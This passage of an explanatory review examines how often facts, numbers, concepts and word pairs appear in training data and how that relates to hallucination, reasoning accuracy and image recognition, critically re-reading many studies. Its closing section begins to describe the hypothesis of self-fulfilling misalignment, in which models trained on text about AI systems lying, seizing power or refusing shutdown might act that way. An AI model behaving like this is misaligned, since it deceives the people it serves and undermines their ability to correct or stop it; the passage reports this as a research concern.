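where n is the number of training documents. For birthdays, the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula guarantees nothing when the share seen once is 20%. It suits facts that have vastly more false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day.

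Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Their version is also much tighter for birthdays:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate depends on how many birthday statements the corpus contains:

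| Birthday statements (N) | Subtracted for sample size | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the example by saying one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. But the guaranteed minimum approaches 20% only when the corpus is very large.

These errors are mainly about people who never appear in the corpus. A model could in principle memorise a birthday that appears only once, and Kalai and colleagues show that an ideal learning procedure would have an error rate of little more than 20%. Real models often fail to learn facts that appear only a few times, as in Lu and Zhang's experiment, so their error rate can be far higher.

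The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them.
- The training statements are true, and each fact has only one wording.
- The training examples are independent, and later questions come up in the same proportions. A test that asks only about obscure people would have a higher error rate than the formula suggests, and one about presidents a lower rate.
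- The model is close to calibrated, which pretraining encourages.

Kalai and colleagues consider it cautious to assume that the training text is true, because they expect errors in it to make hallucination more common. The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters more in practice. A model can often make a reasonable guess at a poet's birthplace from the surname, even if it never saw the birthplace in training, but it can't guess a birthday that way.

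*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship experimentally. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the experiments varied how much of the training set was novel, and hallucination changed as the theory predicts. But the exact weights of the terms differed greatly across model types, model sizes and datasets. An analyst can therefore use the share of facts seen once to compare kinds of fact, but shouldn't use it to predict the error rate.

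### Hallucinations the bound leaves out

A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and declines all others. Neither is calibrated in the sense the theory requires. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the research, OpenAI therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

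Post-training can move a model away from calibration, as OpenAI found when it compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. The bound is therefore much less informative about the assistants most people use than about base models. How often an assistant hallucinates also depends on whether its developer rewards guessing. Most popular tests reward it, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

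Kalai and colleagues reduced models' error rates by having them answer each question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. Their published scores imply that the error rate fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Accuracy also fell, by 10 and 7 percentage points respectively. The training data were the same before and after, so no count of concepts in them could explain the change.

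The bound also gives no information about kinds of facts that rarely appear just once in the training data. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, for example. References to books and articles should also appear more than once, because authors, publishers and indexes all list them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may store titles less well than a database would.

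Other errors have little to do with how often a fact appears. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. The task is difficult because the models read text as tokens rather than letters.

Some other theorems about the inevitability of hallucination show, without using counts, that any model must fail on infinitely many possible inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that the probability of meeting such an input can still be made arbitrarily small, given enough good data and a suitable training method. The inevitability theorems therefore don't provide a hallucination rate that an analyst could compare with a count.

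### Counting the words in questions and answers

The theory predicts a rate for a whole class of facts. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether counts could flag individual answers as hallucinations. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models and built a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training data, leaving out books because of copyright.

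The models answered three question sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, require the models to recall facts. CoQA supplies a passage, and the answer is usually a few words from it. Zhang and colleagues labelled an answer a hallucination if it didn't exactly match a reference answer, then repeated the analysis with a looser rule based on shared words. Both rules count "I don't know" as a hallucination, so the study really measures errors.

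For each question, they counted every sequence of one to five tokens and took the average. One TriviaQA question asks which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, "published on Feb 21, 1848". Its three-token sequences include "on Feb 21", "for the Communist" and "Manifesto", which the tokenizer splits into three pieces. In the counts they list for five of these sequences, "Manifesto" has 1.6 million matches and the other four have about 100,000 between them. An average of raw counts therefore mostly measures the commonest sequence. They also tried a score that is less sensitive to this:

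average of log(count of the sequence / count of the sequence without its last token).

An n-gram model measures how predictable each token is from the few before it, as language models did in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers also counted how often the models' answers appeared in the pretraining data, both in pieces and as whole strings, and used GPT-4o to pick out key phrases from the questions.

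Counts alone were weak detectors of hallucination. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the best counts from the question had an AUC of about 0.6. For CoQA, they were no better than chance (0.5). In all three datasets, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than any count.

The three-token scores of right and wrong answers on TriviaQA differed significantly (p = 0.00003), but the two groups overlapped heavily. With a large sample, a difference can be statistically significant and still be of little use for judging a single answer.

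Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to combine counts with probabilities. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct half the time. The table gives the accuracy of a single cut-off on the answer's probability, then the accuracy of small decision trees, first without average counts and then with them. All results are for the 7-billion-parameter model and use exact matching.

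| Questions | Probability, one cut-off | Probability, tree | With counts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are small. On NQ-Open, the tree that used only probability did worse than a single cut-off, so the gain of 8.5 points over the cut-off is a fairer estimate than the gain of 13.9 over the tree. It is also noisy. The published accuracies for NQ-Open are all multiples of 1/165 after rounding, which suggests five runs with only about 33 test questions each. But the gain was about 10 points under the looser marking rule, so it probably isn't just chance.

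Some of this gain may not come from counts, because the trees with counts also had the probability the model gave to the question, which the other trees lacked. A better comparison would give both sets of trees the same probabilities.

Longer sequences could be more informative than single words, but many never occur in the corpus. In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences had no matches. Some of these were ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him", so a zero count often shows only that the exact wording is missing from the corpus. Zhang and colleagues also note that their results are correlational.

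### Why very common answers were often false

Zhang and colleagues found that the answers that appeared most often in the training data were often false. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be the names of real things, and within that range the more common answers were right more often.

Some of the gain from adding counts comes from recognising a formatting failure that a simple rule could also catch. The prompts contained example questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and the model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer. For example, it wrote "Q:" when asked how many episodes there are in season 6 of *Nashville*, where the correct answer was 16. The string "Q:" is extremely common on the web, so its count is high. On NQ-Open, one branch of a decision tree used the answer's two-token score to isolate 57 wrong answers, and all the examples Zhang and colleagues give from that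 branch are of this kind.

Guessing could produce the same pattern even with perfect formatting. Suppose a model has learned the birthplaces of 400 of 1,000 poets, including 50 born in Florence, and guesses "Florence" for the other 600. If 60 of those guesses are right, 110 of its 650 "Florence" answers will be correct, or 17%. Its answers that name small towns will all be correct, because it gives them only for poets whose birthplaces it has learned, so a common answer is a sign of guessing.

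On CoQA, the frequency of the whole answer was strongly related to its correctness under exact matching, but less so under the looser rule. Answer length may explain some of this, because a longer answer is rarer in any corpus and also less likely to match a reference word for word, even when it is right.

### Names that never appear together

A more specific signal is whether the two entities in a statement ever appear together in the pretraining corpus. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that treats a statement as suspect if they never do. The researchers tested this rule on 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets. GPT-5.2 had marked 385 sentences in these answers as false, and the rule caught about half of them.

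In 59% to 68% of the cases the check missed, the two entities did appear together, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. For example, the check would pass "Dante was born in Ravenna" because many documents mention both Dante and Ravenna, where he died.

This sample contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the rule would flag true statements. That rate depends partly on how well the search works, since aliases and pronouns can make it miss real co-occurrences. A zero count is a good reason to check a statement about two well-known entities, but it is weaker evidence when one of them is an obscure poet who may appear only a few times in the whole corpus.

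### When a more frequent association wins

A model can also give a false answer when it knows the relevant fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a prompt that describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because training text often connects him with relativity. Similarly, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too.

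Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between two associations, one leading to the right answer and the other to a tempting wrong one. Under their assumptions, when both associations lead to their answers with equal confidence,

odds of the wrong answer over the right one ≈ frequency of the wrong association / frequency of the right association.

If the wrong association were 20 times as frequent, the model would favour the wrong answer by about 20 to 1.

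The crucial assumption is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change which association seems more relevant. Hu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the two have rarely appeared together in training. But the assumption excludes much of what a capable model does when it reads a question, and their results suggest that models usually use the prompt. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. On 500 everyday questions, Gemini made 18 mistakes and DeepSeek made 182.

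The models often got the scientist questions wrong even though they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts, which is good evidence that missing knowledge wasn't the only problem. It is weaker evidence about the role of frequency, because nobody outside the companies that built them can count how often most of these models saw each association. For the everyday questions, the researchers took the tempting associations from a database of words that people connect with each other.

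Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, made the account more realistic by adding a second factor, the strength of the link between the words in the question and each association:

odds of the right answer ∝ (overall frequency of the right association / overall frequency of the wrong one) × (strength of its link to the question / strength of the other's link).

A rare association can now win if the question points to it strongly enough.

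To test this, they masked keywords in the scientist questions, such as an award or a university, and measured how much the model's preference between the two names changed. The average change was 0.45 for questions the model got wrong and 0.50 for those it got right, so strong associations were just as common behind correct answers. The errors differed more in how the keywords combined, with two keywords pushing towards opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. Finding one very frequent association in a question is therefore not enough to tell whether the answer is false.

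### Changing the frequency of facts about fictional people

Tong and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency directly, with a dose experiment. They invented 50 pairs of people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in one. They then continued training three existing models on text about these people, changing only each model's last four layers.

The dose, from 0 to 1, controlled how unevenly the text repeated the shared facts. At higher doses, one shared fact appeared relatively more often with one person, and another fact appeared more often with the other. Both facts remained true of both people. The researchers then measured how far the model's preference between the two names shifted when a prompt mentioned one fact instead of the other. They ran the experiment three times for each model and averaged the results:

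| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The preference rose with frequency in all three models. Since the researchers set the frequencies themselves, fame and the other usual confounders can't explain the rise. This result is much better evidence that frequency shifts a model's preferences than the tests on real scientists are.

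The scores are differences in log probability per token. At the highest dose, switching between the two facts changed the ratio of the names' per-token probabilities by a factor of about 1.07 for Llama and 1.8 for Ministral. The slopes differ tenfold between models, so the size of the effect in one model can't be inferred from a result in another. About half of Ministral's increase came in the last step, so its response isn't linear.

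These numbers measure the models' preference between two names rather than how often they answer falsely. A 7% shift will change the answer only when the two names were already almost level, and a strong clue elsewhere in the question could outweigh even the larger shift. The experiment also began after the models had finished pretraining, so repeating a fact during pretraining may have a stronger or weaker effect.

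### Invented medical codes and hospital notes

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between frequency and hallucination. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, they asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes to medical terms in hospital discharge summaries. The codes came from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary in which each concept has a long identification number. The researchers counted a code as a hallucination if it didn't exist in the current US edition.

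The models invented 14% to 19% of their codes when the researchers marked the terms for them. The researchers estimated frequency by using software to find SNOMED concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invented codes was −0.039, so rarer concepts had a very slightly higher share. The correlation with the frequency of the exact wording was −0.006, which was not statistically significant.

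The weak result is probably not due to chance, but it is unclear what the correlation measures. The p-value of 0.0007 for the first correlation implies about 7,700 data points, which would put the true correlation between roughly −0.06 and −0.02.

Counts from hospital notes are a poor substitute for counts from training data. Doctors routinely record that a patient is "oriented to person, place and time", a phrase that probably appears on few websites. A rare inherited disease may have long articles on Wikipedia and in medical journals but hardly ever appear in a discharge summary.

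The study also counted how often the concept appeared, but the task requires the model to link the concept to its code. A model might see "hypertension" millions of times without the code beside it. It would learn the code from published lists and software files, where common and rare concepts may appear about equally often. It also can't work out the code from the meaning of the term. *From memorization to generalization*, a study of similar biomedical vocabularies, describes the identifiers in one of them as semantically arbitrary. Even an accurate count of "hypertension" in the training data might therefore have been a poor predictor of hallucination.

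The choice of statistic could also hide a relationship. Born and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and they don't mention taking logarithms of the counts. Suppose hallucination falls linearly with the logarithm of frequency, and the counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A correlation of −0.24 with the logarithms would shrink to about −0.039 with the raw counts, because a few very common concepts would dominate the calculation.

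Finally, the definition of hallucination covers only invented codes, which leaves out most of the errors. With the terms marked, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its codes were real but wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.2. If models tend to give a common concept's code in place of a rarer concept's code, frequency could affect these errors without affecting the number of invented codes.

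The result shows that a hospital can't use the frequency of a condition in its own records to decide which codes to check, but exposure during training may still matter. A more direct test of exposure would be to count how often each term appears near its code in a public corpus, then compare the logarithm of that count with both kinds of error in a model trained on the same text.

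## Comparing counts with reasoning and image recognition

A model can't work out a poet's birthplace by reasoning, so it will often get it wrong if the fact was rare in its training data. But the procedure for multiplying 24 × 18 also works for 23 × 18, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well on both, however often each number appeared in the data. If it does much better with common numbers, it is probably relying at least partly on something else, such as remembered answers.

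The same argument applies to comparing two countries or diagnosing a patient, though less cleanly, because those tasks need facts as well as reasoning.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran this test on three models trained on the Pile. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They counted the whole numbers in the Pile, then asked the models to multiply numbers up to about 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Their measure was

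performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap for the first number in the question was 77.6 percentage points. Ranking questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the answer widened the gap to 89.9 points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points.

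Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and warned of possible confounders. An obvious one is the size of the numbers, since people write small and round numbers most often and these are also the easiest to multiply. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, so if the most frequent ones are mostly 1 to 10, the gap is between accuracy on questions like 2 × 37 and accuracy on questions like 87 × 37. A child who used the right procedure would also do better on the first kind.

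Numbers of similar size make a fairer comparison. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher for multiplications with 24 than for those with the less common 23. This is only one pair, though, and a full analysis would include size and roundness as well as frequency. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, but GPT-J may have seen the particular multiplications much less often.

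Some of the largest gaps come from very few questions. The gap reached 82.7 points for converting minutes to seconds, but that task had only 79 questions, or about eight in each tenth. GPT-J reached 100% accuracy with 16 examples on converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, and the gap disappeared.

### Whether newer models still show the gap

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on a current model, and high accuracy would make the result hard to interpret. Above 90% accuracy,

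largest possible gap = 10 × (100 − accuracy in %),

which is the gap if every error falls in the least frequent tenth. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy on two-digit problems was 97.7% to 99.6%, so the gap could be at most 23 points at the lower figure and 4 at the higher. Accuracy fell with four and six digits, so a new test would need longer numbers. Models split long numbers into several tokens, and the analyst would have to decide whether to count the whole number or its pieces.

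The models in that study were also sensitive to the format of the problems. Putting a vertical bar between the digits lowered the fully trained model's accuracy from 85.9% to 56.3%. The arithmetic procedure is the same with or without bars, which suggests that the models depended partly on a familiar format. But the bars also change the tokens, and the two conditions used different problems.

A task can be rare even when the words or numbers in it are common. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on common and rare versions of the same tasks. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, while five other models did much better on the common versions of at least some tasks. The paper also tested shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet. When the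 decoded text was a likely sentence, o1 did equally well on a common and a rare cipher. With less likely sentences, its accuracy fell and it did better on the common cipher, an effect of frequency that near-perfect scores had hidden.

Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a task. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted two tasks, comparison and modular addition, into OLMo's pretraining text at chosen frequencies, then trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. A gap in GPT-J is therefore weak evidence about a model many times its size.

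The evidence on whether models handle common numbers better than rare ones is mixed. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites 2023 work in which accuracy followed the frequency of the numbers far more closely than model size. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers. However, it tested models that turn text into vectors rather than models that write answers, and it inferred frequency from the length of each number's vector instead of counting occurrences.

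In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues recovered numbers with near-perfect accuracy from the vectors that represent them in language models. They found that the remaining imprecision explains much of the models' error in elementary arithmetic. Imprecision could be an alternative explanation to frequency, or frequency could have its effect through imprecision, if models learn less precise vectors for rare numbers.

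*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, gives some support to the second possibility. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four corpora and examined nine models trained on them. Models trained on corpora where large numbers were less rare tended to represent large numbers further apart, and models that did so were better at comparing numbers. But four corpora provide at most four different frequency distributions, which is very few for a correlation.

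### How a model learns which country is larger

Most of these studies test finished models, but Chan and colleagues followed models through training to see when the models relied on frequency and when they stopped.

Their counts up to each checkpoint combined names such as "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.". They asked about every pair in both orders, and recorded which name the model considered more probable at the first token where the two names differ. They then fitted

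log-odds of choosing A = position + a × log(mentions of A / mentions of B) + b × log(value of A / value of B),

where A is the entity named first and "value" is the true quantity, such as area. For France and Brazil, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is 0.50 for mentions and −1.19 for area. A model with a large *a* and a small *b* will choose France, and one with a large *b* will correctly choose Brazil. If the position term dominates, the model will choose whichever country comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what they are.

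Their small models had 163 million parameters and trained twice on about a billion tokens. Ordinary text alone was not enough to teach such small models the task, so Chan and colleagues mixed in sentences that stated correct comparisons in the same wording as the test. The share of these sentences determined how far the models got:

| Share of comparison sentences | Choosing by frequency | Choosing by position | Choosing by true area |
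|---|---|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Continues to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | The same | For a short period | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The same | Never dominant | Within the first 1,000 steps |

To test whether the models had simply memorised the comparisons, Chan and colleagues left 20% of the country pairs out of the added sentences. A model trained on the rest did about as well on the missing pairs, so it had learned something about each country that it could apply to new pairs.

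Next, they changed how evenly the text mentioned the countries. The frequency phase was strongest when the ordinary text followed its natural, roughly Zipfian distribution. When both the ordinary text and the added sentences mentioned all countries about equally often, the phase nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct answers soonest. An earlier abstract, which gives the models' size as 124 million parameters, says the phase disappears, but the full paper says only that it weakens. To even out the mentions, the researchers had to select different text, with less about American politics, for instance, and they acknowledge that this change of subject could have affected the result.

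The OLMo 2 models went through the phases in the same order, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never reached the last one, in which models choose by area. The 32-billion-parameter model reached it after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion.

Choosing the more familiar country works surprisingly often, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. If mentions and area both follow bell curves on logarithmic scales, with their correlation of 0.62, the chance that the more frequently mentioned of two random countries is also the larger is

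1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π ≈ 0.71.

A model that knew nothing about geography could therefore score about 71% on "which is larger?", though only about 29% on "which is smaller?".

This also explains why accuracy can fall as training continues. The smallest OLMo 2 model got 67% of the area comparisons right after 5 billion tokens and 44% after 693 billion. It had moved from a rule that is often right to choosing by position, which is right half the time at best when every pair appears in both orders. At the end of this training stage, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 74%, hardly better than the frequency rule would, so the score alone doesn't show that the model was by then taking area into account.

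The influence of frequency does not disappear completely. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was also the one mentioned more often.

### Diagnosing patients by counting words

Jia and colleagues tested how well counts alone would do on a task that seems to require reasoning. They used 719 medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset, each of which describes a patient and asks for the most likely of five diagnoses.

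GPT-4o picked out five symptoms or other clinical details from each description. The researchers then searched the corpus for each possible diagnosis and for each detail near it, and combined the counts using Naive Bayes. This method starts from how common a diagnosis is and multiplies by how often each detail goes with it:

chance of diagnosis d ∝ C(d)/N × C(d, x₁)/C(d) × … × C(d, xₖ)/C(d).

Here C(d) is the diagnosis's count, C(d, x₁) is its co-occurrence count with the first detail, k is the number of details and N is the size of the corpus. N is the same for every diagnosis, so it can be dropped. Taking logarithms and adding 0.001 to each count gives

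score = Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + 0.001) − (k − 1) × log(C(d) + 0.001).

One question describes a woman with double vision, weakness and a drooping eyelid. These are the counts in RedPajama for two of the wrong answers:

| | Polymyositis | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 58,044 | 337,568 |
| With "muscle weakness" | 13,024 | 16,886 |
| With "double vision" | 225 | 654 |
| With "difficulty climbing stairs" | 103 | 49 |
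| With "drooping eyelid" | 3 | 16 |
| With "diminished motor strength" | 0 | 0 |
| Score | −30.2 | −34.9 |

For polymyositis, the calculation is 9.47 + 5.42 + 4.63 + 1.10 − 6.91 − 4 × 10.97 = −30.2. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis appears with three of the details more often, but it scores lower because it is nearly six times as common overall. The correct answer, myasthenia gravis, scored highest, at −25.7. It appeared near "muscle weakness" 49,856 times and near "double vision" 5,363 times.

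The method is overconfident because it treats every detail as independent evidence, even when two details, such as "muscle weakness" and "diminished motor strength", mean nearly the same thing. The scores in this example imply that myasthenia gravis is about 88 times as likely as polymyositis. With counts from Dolma, the method gave its first choice a probability above 99% on 27.4% of the questions, but only 59.4% of those choices were correct.

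Even so, it matched the language models trained on similar text:

| | Counts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma and OLMo 7B | 46.7% | 44.1% |
| RedPajama and LLaMA 65B | 44.5% | 47.0% |

Guessing would score 20%. These are old models, so the result doesn't show that counting could match a current one. The counting method also relied on GPT-4o to read the description and decide which details mattered. But when Jia and colleagues gave this job to Qwen2.5-32B, a weaker model on these questions, the Dolma counts still scored 44.0%.

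OLMo was probably not just counting co-occurrences, because it would then have got mostly the same questions right as the counts did. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, only the counts on 21.9%, and only OLMo on 19.3%. If their successes had been unrelated, both would have been right on 20.6% (0.467 × 0.441). The correlation between their successes was only about 0.17, and some of that could come from questions that are easy by any method.

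Equal accuracy doesn't show that two systems use the same method. To test whether a model relies on co-occurrence counts, an analyst should compare each of its answers, right or wrong, with the answer predicted from the counts. When the diagnosis predicted from the counts is wrong, a model that relies on co-occurrence should choose it more often than a model that doesn't.

### Test sentences that appeared in the training data

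Counts can also test whether a model does well because its training data included the questions. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) searched the Pile and RedPajama for 1,267 sentences from WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. It found none in the Pile and 22 in RedPajama. Each of the 22 appeared once, in an academic paper.

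Four LLaMA models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22 sentences than on the rest, with p-values from 0.054 to 0.267. This null result is weak, partly because one exposure is very few. Also, with 22 sentences and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is 19 percentage points, so the test could have missed a sizeable benefit.

When Gevers and colleagues reworded the test sentences so that the gap came at the end, the largest LLaMA model's accuracy fell from 77% to 67%, and the largest Pythia model's fell from 63% to 52%. None of the original sentences appeared in Pythia's training data, so exact copies can't explain its drop.

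Rewording may not be the only cause, because the researchers also changed the scoring. They compared the probability of the words after the gap for the original sentences, but the probability of the two candidate words themselves for the new ones. A common word usually has a higher probability than a rare one, so the new scoring may have made word frequency matter more.

### Counting what appears in pictures

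CLIP is the best-known model that learns from images with captions. It turns images and text into vectors and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. To classify a photo, it compares the photo's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because nobody trains the model specifically to recognise the test categories, but it may have seen thousands of captioned photos of goldfish during pretraining.

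Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this matters. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted them in five pretraining datasets, in three steps:

1. **Captions.** They reduced words to their dictionary forms and built an inverted index. For a concept with several words, such as "tropical kingbird", they counted captions that contained all the words, even if the words weren't together.
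2. **Pictures.** RAM++, a model that tags images, checked each picture for the concepts, using descriptions that a language model had written.
3. **Matches.** They counted the pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept.

Captions often don't describe what is in the picture. In LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million picture-caption pairs from the web, 5% of captions shared no concept with their picture. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, the figure was 36%.

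Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the matched count. If a tenfold increase in examples adds 10 percentage points, going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times as many examples. The pattern held for all ten CLIP models and for 24 image-generation models, whose images Udandarao and colleagues scored for attractiveness and how well they matched the prompt.

Errors by the tagging model could produce some of this pattern. If a bird is hard to recognise, RAM++ may miss it in the pretraining pictures, which lowers its count, and CLIP may also miss it in the test. Low accuracy would then go with a low count even if frequency had no effect. However, the trend also appeared with counts from captions alone, which don't depend on image recognition.

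Udandarao and colleagues checked two other explanations:

- **Similar pictures.** Common concepts may do better because the pretraining data contain near-copies of the test images. The researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million and analysed a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply, but the trend remained.
- **The mix of concepts on the web.** Concept counts in the web datasets were strongly correlated with one another (0.63 to 0.97), so agreement between those datasets is weak evidence. The researchers therefore tested models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts. The trend appeared there too.

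The artificial data help to separate a concept's frequency from its fame, since the designers decided what to include, but only partly. An image generator may draw obscure things badly, and CLIP would then learn from worse examples.

The researchers also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The gap was smaller for the more capable models. Some of the gap may exist because certain categories are hard to tell apart, since a wormsnake is easy to confuse with other snakes.

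### Objects in unusual combinations

A model could learn from far less data if it could recognise objects in combinations it had never seen. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP can do this with real photos. They selected test examples whose objects each appeared in the pretraining data but never all together. CLIP had to find the photo that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photo.

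When searching for photos, CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, it did slightly worse. In both cases, the researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

If one object appears in 100 pictures and another in a million, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, while the ordinary mean is about 500,000. The geometric mean gives the rare object much more weight, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that the rare object limits performance.

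Some of the combinations classed as new probably did appear in the training data. An object counted only if it appeared in both the picture and its caption, and people often leave background objects out of captions. CLIP's training data may include many pictures of a dog beside a lamp with captions that don't mention the lamp.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that word combinations do matter. They measured how unusual a pair is by its pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Jiang and colleagues also used for facts. Here, PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words share a caption and how often they would by chance.

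Suppose that, in a million captions, 1,000 mention a broom and 10,000 mention a kitchen. If the two were independent, about 10 captions would mention both. If 100 do, the PMI is log 10. Two very common objects can still have a low PMI if they rarely appear together.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from ImageNet with another object, and tested whether CLIP could identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97. That correlation must have been calculated from averages over groups of pictures, because a gap of 14 points implies a correlation of only about 0.07 for single pictures, if PMI follows a bell curve and accuracy is near 50%.

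Generated pictures of odd pairs might also be of lower quality. To avoid this, Qu and Xie pasted a small image of a second object onto real photos. Pasting in an object that rarely appears with the main one lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.75. Training CLIP further on such edited photos almost removed the effect for other edited photos, but made little difference for the generated pictures.

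The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right item was among the first ten results, while Qu and Xie required CLIP's first choice among ImageNet's categories to be correct. CLIP can apparently recognise objects in unfamiliar combinations, but less reliably than in familiar ones, and the first-ten test may be too lenient to detect the difference.

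Models built on CLIP can have the same weakness. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, and found that its accuracy also rose with the PMI of the words in the question and answer. On yes-or-no questions, it tended to answer "yes" when the concepts often appeared together, whatever the correct answer was. Testing it only on questions where the correct answer was "yes" would have made this tendency look like image recognition.

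## Comparing counts with safety behaviour

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that lie, seize power or refuse to shut down. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will predict that an AI behaves badly, and will then behave badly itself once its developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of the people the system is supposed to serve. This is a frequency explanation because it attributes the model's behaviour to how often misbehaving AI systems appear in its training data.

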